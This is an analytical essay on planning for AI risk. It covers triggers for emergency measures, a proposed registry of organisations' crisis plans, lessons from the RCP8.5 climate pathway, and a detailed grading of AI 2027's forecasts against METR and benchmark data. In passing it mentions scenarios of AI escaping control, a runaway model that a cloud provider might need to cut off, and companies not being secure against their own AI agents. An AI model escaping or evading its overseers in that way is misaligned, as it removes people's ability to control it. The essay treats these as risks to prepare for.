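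Mengesha, Collins and colleagues recommend that governments choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance and check their working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators. Both steps require few resources, and the pilot's results suggest that governments should take them early. The raters thought that all but one of the capabilities they examined would need advance preparation, and that some scenarios in which AI escapes control would require 12 of these capabilities at once.

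These results only illustrate the method. The researchers had time to rate 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, they picked the more severe, and they acknowledge that most of their library resembles a future of rapid AI progress. A capability that looks useful across the whole library may therefore be much less useful if AI progress plateaus. Weighting all the scenarios equally doesn't correct this, because dangers that appear in more of the scenarios still count for more. Twelve of the 15 scenarios in an older American planning exercise involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it. A government also can't use the method to decide when to start paying for the capabilities it identifies.

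### Signposts and triggers

A signpost is an observable sign of which path the world is on, and a trigger is the level at which an agreed action starts. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider when AI can independently complete software projects that take several weeks. Another of their triggers is reached when AI systems largely automate more than half of AI research.

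The right signpost depends on the action it triggers. Sarma and colleagues want the capabilities a model shows in tests to trigger security measures before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for workers can be triggered by changes in employment and wages, which are easier to interpret than a test score. But a government can't create a benefits system in a month, so it has to pass the laws and build the offices beforehand and use a jump in unemployment only to start the payments.

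The table of losses can also show whether a trigger is strict enough. Suppose the government gives the fast scenario a 40% chance and has begun preparing. It has chosen a trigger for emergency measures that it expects to go off in 90% of fast futures and 20% of all others. If the trigger goes off, the chance of the fast scenario becomes

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%.

That is above the 64% threshold, so the government should act. If the trigger would go off in 40% of the other futures, the chance rises only to 60%, and the government needs more evidence before halting an industry. This calculation assumes that the trigger is equally likely to go off in the slow and plateau scenarios, and that the losses haven't changed by the time it does.

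Nobody knows these rates for AI, so some triggers will be wrong. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage a warning system's credibility and lead to pressure for weaker standards, while missed warnings let harm build up. Tests can also become less useful as models improve. According to Sarma and colleagues, GPT-3 scored about 43% on a well-known test of expert knowledge in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which the leading models' scores were too close for the test to distinguish them. A plan that relies on one test as its signpost could lose it within a few years.

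Sarma and colleagues are wary of triggers that start a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached huge numbers of users very quickly, but no single milestone changed policy much. They argue that people can't specify the important thresholds well in advance or foresee the appropriate response, so a trigger should prompt a reassessment. But commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues point out, and a company that promises only to reassess can always find a reason to continue.

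Both concerns are reasonable, and how automatic a trigger should be depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Extra testing or a second inspection can start automatically because either does little harm if the alarm is false. For something as disruptive as a national halt, the trigger could require named officials to meet within a week and publish their decision. They would keep their discretion but would find it harder to ignore the warning.

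People may also ignore a signpost until a source they trust confirms it. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many people changed their forecasts only after this report, although Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. They did react late, but waiting for an outside estimate wasn't foolish, because AI companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress. A plan should state in advance whose measurement will count, and its author should make sure that somebody funds that measurement.

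### Plans that depend on other plans

A company's emergency plan may require help from a government or a cloud provider that has a different plan. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and include little about how everyone would respond together if prevention failed. Each company would bear its own costs of preparing a joint response but gain only part of the benefit, so companies prepare too little.

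Uncertain thresholds make cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When participants didn't know exactly how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even though they wanted to cooperate. People preparing for AI face a similar problem, because nobody knows which capability would be too dangerous or how others would respond when it appeared.

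Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each submit plans for responding to them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps. For example, an AI company might expect its cloud provider to cut off a runaway model within minutes, while the provider intends to wait for a court order. Organisations could also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

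The proposed registry draws on experience in nuclear safety, public health and infrastructure protection, but nobody has tested it on AI. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might submit impressive plans they could not or would not carry out, which could create a false sense of security. Companies and governments also have reasons to hide their capabilities from rivals. He suggests starting within one country or between two allies, and holding regular tabletop exercises. The exercises may be the most useful part, because a provider that has promised to cut off a model within minutes can test whether it is able to.

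### A climate pathway that people read as a forecast

Climate researchers have shared scenarios for decades and use them for both mitigation and adaptation. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* describes three purposes: estimating the results of current policies, assessing worst-case risks, and working out what it would take to prevent extreme warming. For example, an energy ministry might use a low-emissions pathway to decide how fast to close coal plants, while an engineer might use a high-emissions pathway to work out how much warming a sea wall should withstand.

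The best-known high pathway was RCP8.5, named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences would add to the planet by 2100. According to RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), researchers began work in 2007 on a small set of pathways that would cover 99% of the scenarios already published. One therefore had to be extreme, whether or not anyone expected it to happen.

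Many people read the climate scenario RCP8.5 as a forecast. *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) quotes two prominent scientists who defended calling it a "business-as-usual" pathway as late as 2021. They specified that it assumed no climate policies, but "business as usual" sounds like a prediction. Banks and insurers had a better use for the high-end scenarios. According to IntelliNews, they used them as a stress case to check whether they could survive something worse than they expected.

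*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), published in April 2026, describes seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. According to the paper, the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. Hausfather (2026) estimates in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that the new "high" scenario would lead to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.9°C for RCP8.5.

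President Trump announced in May that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. He apparently meant the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. As McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck*, the panel had published no such admission, and it neither develops nor owns the scenarios. Pielke claims that the retired scenarios describe "impossible futures" and that the research built on them has "a foundation of sand". That goes further than Van Vuuren and colleagues, who judged their emissions implausible from today's starting point and describe plausibility as a subjective judgement that changes over time.

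Pielke has a point that RCP8.5 was never very likely. Hausfather finds a gap of about 1.7°C between SSP5-8.5 and the path that current policies imply. He attributes roughly 0.7°C of this to real progress in cutting emissions. The rest reflects how unlikely the old high-end scenarios always were. Researchers could properly use those scenarios as a worst case, but presenting the results as what would probably happen misled readers.

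The World Climate Research Programme warns in an explainer that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 without the highest emissions pathway, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond to a given amount of emissions. Even in the "medium" scenario, which continues the policies of 2025, Hausfather finds a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150. The energy ministry can therefore drop the old pathway, but the sea wall's designer may still need to plan for some of the temperatures that pathway produced.

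People planning for AI should likewise consider the speed of AI progress separately from the harm AI could cause. Even if superintelligence is decades away, a severe AI-assisted cyberattack could happen next year, so ruling out the fast scenario wouldn't remove the need for cyber defence.

Van Vuuren and colleagues give their new scenarios no probabilities, because estimating them requires judgements that climate researchers don't widely share. They do warn against treating the medium scenario as the most likely. The history of RCP8.5 suggests that readers will supply their own probabilities if they are given none. Even a rough label such as "worst case, for stress tests only" would have made RCP8.5 harder to misread.

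Climate scenarios also go out of date while people are still working with them. In the previous round, five years passed between the emissions data and the final climate model runs, and by then several of the projected years were already over. Preparing AI scenarios that slowly would be a much bigger problem, because the fast scenario could begin and end within five years.

### If 2027 is decisive, and if it isn't

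thezvi gives a simple test for plans about AI. A plan is bad if it needs more time than a decisive 2027 would allow. It is also bad if it assumes that the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

In the invented example, waiting fails the first half of the test. Emergency measures can fail the second, because a government that halts an industry over a danger that doesn't appear may have no money or public support left to deal with one that develops more slowly. Preparation passes both halves only if the important parts are ready within months. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time on the shortest AI timelines they take seriously.

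thezvi reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasters now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. If that counts as the fast scenario, only a forecaster at the very top of this range would pass the 64% threshold for emergency measures. But if late preparation loses 80 instead of 40, the threshold falls to 37%, and nearly the whole range is above it. On these numbers, the forecasters' disagreement matters less than whether the preparations would be ready.

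thezvi has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027, and concludes that people need more time. A halt could provide it, and the government could include a fallback by making the halt expire after a year unless legislators renewed it. Suppose this cut the losses from emergency measures to 35 in the slow scenario and 30 in the plateau. Compared with preparation that is ready on time, the halt would then have the lower expected loss once the fast scenario's chance exceeded about 41%. But an expiry date might also tempt companies to keep their chips and staff ready and wait for the halt to end. If they did, emergency measures would lose more than 20 in the fast scenario, and the threshold would rise again.

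## Grading the scenario and revising it

Once a scenario's first dates have passed, its writers can pick out the testable claims, decide how each one turned out, and score them. They then estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, work out what caused the misses, and revise the scenario, including its later dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, did this for the first nine months of their scenario, and their group has repeated the exercise since.

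### Claims that events can settle

Many sentences in a story must be made more precise before anyone can score them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the real gap between the leading American companies to be more like zero to two months. A commenter on their post asked which company they thought was ahead. Unless the writers name the leader and say how they measure the lead, another grader could reach a different answer from the same facts.

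Some claims carry no risk of being wrong because they are already true when they are made. For example, the scenario describes how companies train a model to follow a written specification of its behaviour. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in its grading that this was already true when the scenario was published, so it deserves no credit.

Outsiders can sometimes make a vague forecast testable. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 without defining it precisely. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* specifies what would count and what earlier progress would be needed for the prediction to be likely. Checkpoints like these can show before 2027 that the forecast is failing.

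### Estimating the pace

Writers can give a Brier score to any claim that has a probability. Most claims in a story concern a quantity on a date, and for these writers can estimate a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the story. If AI reaches a benchmark score ten months after publication and the story places it at six and a half months, the multiplier for that claim is 6.5/10, or 0.65.

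If the pace p stays constant, an event in month t of the story arrives in month t/p. At a pace of 0.65, an event in month 24 arrives in about month 37 (24/0.65). Counting from the publication of *AI 2027* in April 2025, an event the story sets in April 2027 would arrive about the end of April 2028.

But the pace may change. If the writers do their grading in month g, and the world moves at pace q from then on, the event arrives in month

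g + (t − p × g)/q.

With g = 10 and p = 0.65, the world has covered 6.5 months of the story, and 17.5 remain before the event. If the world then speeds up to the story's pace, the event arrives in about month 28. If it slows to half the story's pace, the event arrives in month 45.

There are reasons to expect changes in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that a constant 65% pace would put the scenario's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, between late 2027 and mid-2029. But they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

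A new technique can speed up AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and credited it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. AI could also speed up its own development. The scenario already includes this second effect, so applying a constant multiplier means assuming that the real acceleration will follow the fictional curve, only later and more slowly.

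### The February 2026 grade

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions and grouped them into categories. Averages over the categories ranged from 58% to 66%, and they put the overall pace at roughly 65%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. What they had been most unsure about was how capable AI would become with a given amount of computing, and they could check capabilities directly. This is a good reason, but the choice has a large effect on the dates:

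| Multiplier | Source | An event in month 24 arrives in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest average over categories | Month 41 (September 2028) |
| 0.65 | Overall figure | Month 37 (about the end of April 2028) |
| 0.75 | Mean of individual predictions | Month 32 (December 2027) |
| 0.84 | Median of individual predictions | Month 29 (August 2027) |

The same 15 grades can therefore support dates more than a year apart, depending on how they're weighted. The authors chose the less flattering average here, but writers who publish their weights along with the scenario can't later be suspected of choosing the more convenient one.

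The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The revenue forecast was slightly too low. It predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than a leading company's did in the story. But valuations move in jumps, because investors usually set a new one only when a company raises money. A few months later, Lifland wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that valuations had gone from 44% of the predicted pace to roughly on trend.

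METR's time horizons show how much a grade can depend on which prediction the grader uses for comparison. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the original forecasting model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the faulty graph that the authors had shared.

### A revised starting point

The research speed-up, or "uplift", is how much faster AI makes the software side of AI research. Second Thoughts called it the most important component of the forecast and objected that the 65% average hid its grade of 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the grade was so low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting point, which was how much AI was helping researchers in April 2025.

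For example, suppose the writers thought AI was making research 1.3 times as fast at the start, and predicted 1.6 for today. They now believe the true figure was 1.1 at the start and is 1.35 today. Measured from the old starting point, the speed-up has grown by 0.05 instead of the predicted 0.3, which is 17% of the predicted pace. Measured from the new one, it has grown by 0.25, which is 83%.

The lower figure, 17%, shows that the writers overestimated how useful AI already was. The higher one, 83%, is a better guide to how fast AI is improving. A grader should publish both, because readers who see only the lower figure will think progress has almost stopped, and the higher figure alone would hide the writers' mistake about the present.

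The forecasters had reasons to lower their estimate. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median doubling of their coding speed, but research speeds up by less than coding does, because experiments have to wait for computing power.

### Events without numbers

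Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were on pace. AI companies advertised agents as personal assistants that could order food or book a trip, but few people used them. Coding agents did much better, and by September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year. Fewer people than the scenario predicted gave coding agents instructions through workplace chat programs, but this difference hardly matters.

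The narrow lead between companies matters much more. If the real leader is at most two months ahead, a plan that relies on one company pausing has a much weaker basis, even if the story's dates turn out exactly right.

### The August 2026 regrade

A note added to the February post in July reported that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%. The full regrade followed on 16 August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined. Kokotajlo used 75%. An "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. It would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

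The group had also changed its grading rules. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and split the research speed-up into separate figures for public and internal models. Some of the rise from 65% to 75% may come from these changes. Regrading the February data under the August rules would show how much.

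The AI Futures Project thought the scenario's early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had held up very well, but the mid-2026 chapter, in which China "wakes up", had not. It had seen no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority. But the scenario had put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, close to the gap of about seven months that one analysis found. The project also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached OpenBrain's level of security, because neither company was yet secure against its own AI agents.

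The scenario's largest numerical error was on public attention to AI. The survey its writers had chosen showed no increase, though AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. Perhaps they should have, but writers who look for better measures only after a miss will improve their grades without forecasting any better, so the original miss should stay in the record.

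### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The group's forecasts first moved later. When it published a new model at the end of 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario and put his own prediction at "around 2030", as The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported. In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. These are the medians for an Automated Coder:

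| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the April change. METR had improved its tests, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered, from three years to one, the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. The first three reasons come from measurements, but the last is a judgement about what the measurements mean, and it could be wrong even if METR's figures are exact.

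In August the group added forecasts based on revenue and on the coding speed-up. The simplest version assumes that the speed-up minus one, which is zero when AI makes no difference, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times, and that each doubling took five months. The speed-up minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

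The result depends heavily on the starting speed-up. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 times, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its estimate was too low because enthusiastic users had avoided taking part. Starting from 4 moves the date to September 2027, and starting from 1.2 moves it to May 2029.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, the speed-up and revenue, gave him almost the same date, and that the 75% pace gave a similar one. This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because the same few people chose the inputs to every method, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views. Lifland had also looked at the simple model's results before choosing his inputs for the speed-up. His 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

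### Five months ahead of the story

METR researchers spent 12 August to 29 October examining Anthropic's internal data. They published their conclusions on 5 November, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises them. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but called this very uncertain and said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark results gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI use was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

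Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. A rough check gives the same answer: if progress is 1.9 times as fast overall, and AI accounts for 80% of the additional 0.9, its contribution is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. In the scenario, AI's contribution reaches this level about five months later, around April 2027.

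The group had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 times by November below 4%. All the authors now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

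When an outcome with a 4% chance occurs, the forecasters may have been unlucky, their model may be wrong, or the measurement may be inaccurate. Lifland and colleagues took seriously the possibility that their model was wrong, but couldn't yet say how. They also made a new forecast by keeping only the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In half of those, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027. This result deserves little weight because it comes from a small, unusual part of a model that had just failed. Their simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, are more useful.

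### Behind schedule and speeding up

The August and November findings can both be right. The August figure averages results since April 2025, many of which outsiders can see, such as revenue and valuations. The November figure covers how much AI was speeding up one company at one time, and it draws on models the company had not released.

Early delays can keep the world's average pace below the scenario's even after the world starts moving faster than the story. Suppose the world moved at 75% of the scenario's pace for the first 16 months, until August 2026, and at 150% after that. By November it would have covered 12 + 4.5 = 16.5 of the story's first 19 months, so a grader would report an average pace of 87%. The world would catch up in April 2027.

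In August the group still graded the research speed-up as far behind the other measures, but in November it put AI's contribution ahead of schedule. METR dates the start of the acceleration to October 2025. If METR is right, the August estimate of the speed-up was probably too low, even if the overall figure of 75% was reasonable.

### Doubts about the November estimate

METR raised most of the important doubts. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. But further automation of research could make the estimate too low.

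The first concern has some independent support. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports an earlier expectation that time horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check would be about four times as long as on METR's own tasks. They turned out to be around 20 times as long, and the paper changes its view of the coming year as a result. A grader should treat any large miss the same way, by stating which number was wrong and by how much, then revising the forecast.

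Staff opinions add little evidence. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised another survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

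Readers also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from METR's report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check but argues that the missing details could help other developers go faster. His reason is plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about some of the findings.

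In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* said it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun, because one strong model, Claude Mythos, might have come from an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic couldn't keep up. METR now says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counters Todd's main alternative explanation for Anthropic, the only company METR examined, but it doesn't show that OpenAI or Google has sped up by the same amount.

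thezvi thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His position fits the evidence best. METR's estimate is a good reason to expect faster progress, but one partly secret study of one company is not enough to make 2027 the date that everyone should plan around.

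### The record of earlier forecasts

Kokotajlo's 2021 story has few numbers, so nobody can calculate a pace for it in the same way. Its errors also go in opposite directions, since the chip export restrictions came earlier than in the story and the rise in AI propaganda never came. Each error needs its own explanation, because moving every date by the same factor would fix one and make the other worse.

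A pace multiplier only makes sense for things that progress steadily, such as computing power or test scores. Shell's 1972 scenarios put the oil shock about two years too late. Dividing the predicted wait by the actual one would give a pace of more than 2, but that number wouldn't help correct the other dates, because an embargo doesn't come about through steady progress. For wars, elections and treaties, a grader can only record whether the event happened, when, and why.

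Surveys give a scenario's writers something to compare their record with. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people for forecasts of the coming year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
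| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Like *AI 2027*, the forecasters expected too much progress on SWE-bench and too much public concern. Their revenue forecast was much worse, at about half the true figure. One cause was that the survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 as its starting figure, which was already out of date. But tripling the correct figure, as the bolder forecasters might have done, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

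The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores for these forecasts average 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.5 from answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. The organisers had to cancel a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category. Scenario writers should decide in advance what to do if a measure disappears.

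Forecasters who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later, so Epoch AI could learn very little from those results about which group was right about the 2030s. The same caution applies to *AI 2027*, which a reader commenting at Second Thoughts described as two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap after that. Most of the grades so far concern the first story. Lifland expects evidence about the leap to appear before it happens, but thinks people will have to look for it carefully. METR's study is the best evidence of that kind so far, which is why it affected his forecast more than another good benchmark score would have.

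### Grading one's own story

Authors who grade themselves can choose easy claims, pick weights that favour them, revise the starting point, or replace a measure on which they did badly. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclosed most of the choices they made of this kind, some of which lowered their grade. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's review from the autumn of 2025, was more generous. It found that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September, and that progress was only about a month behind the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo counted SWE-bench as a clear miss for the same summer.

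"One month behind" also understates the delay. Covering five months of the story in six is a pace of 83%, and at that pace an event the scenario places in month 24 would happen almost five months late.

A group that wants a trustworthy grade can give its list of claims, resolution rules and weights to an outsider before the first prediction comes due. Two graders could then score the list separately and publish their disagreements. The original authors would still be best able to explain the misses, because they know why they made each prediction.

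The grader also needs to know what a forecast assumes. In August the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would apply only if AI developed as fast as technically possible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for delays such as government action, although some of the authors were assuming none. The new rule is clearer, but if AI companies slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive urged in September, the project could blame any delay in the predicted events on that. It should say now what would count as a deliberate slowdown and how much delay it could explain.

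### When to re-date and when to discard

Re-dating a scenario makes sense when events happen in roughly the expected order and for the expected reasons, and when most of the measures that matter are early or late by a similar factor. *AI 2027* met these conditions fairly well in August 2026, and could keep its story with later dates for coding automation. The chapter on China's awakening needed rewriting because it was wrong about events rather than timing, and a planner relying on that chapter should have stopped using it.

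Writers should discard a scenario when an assumption it depends on fails. The most important assumption in *AI 2027* is that AI which automates coding will greatly speed up AI research. If companies automated coding and progress stayed at its old rate for a year, moving the forecast for superintelligence to 2030 would only hide the problem. The writers would need a new story about what was holding research back. They would also need a new story if superintelligence seemed close for some reason other than automated research.

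Another warning sign is when the writers postpone the same event by a year every year. The grades are then no longer bringing them closer to a date, even if each revision seems reasonable at the time. The writers can guard against this by recording at each revision what they expect to see before the next one. After November 2026, for example, Lifland and colleagues could write down how fast they expect Anthropic to be improving its models by the following May, and what figure would make them return to their August dates.
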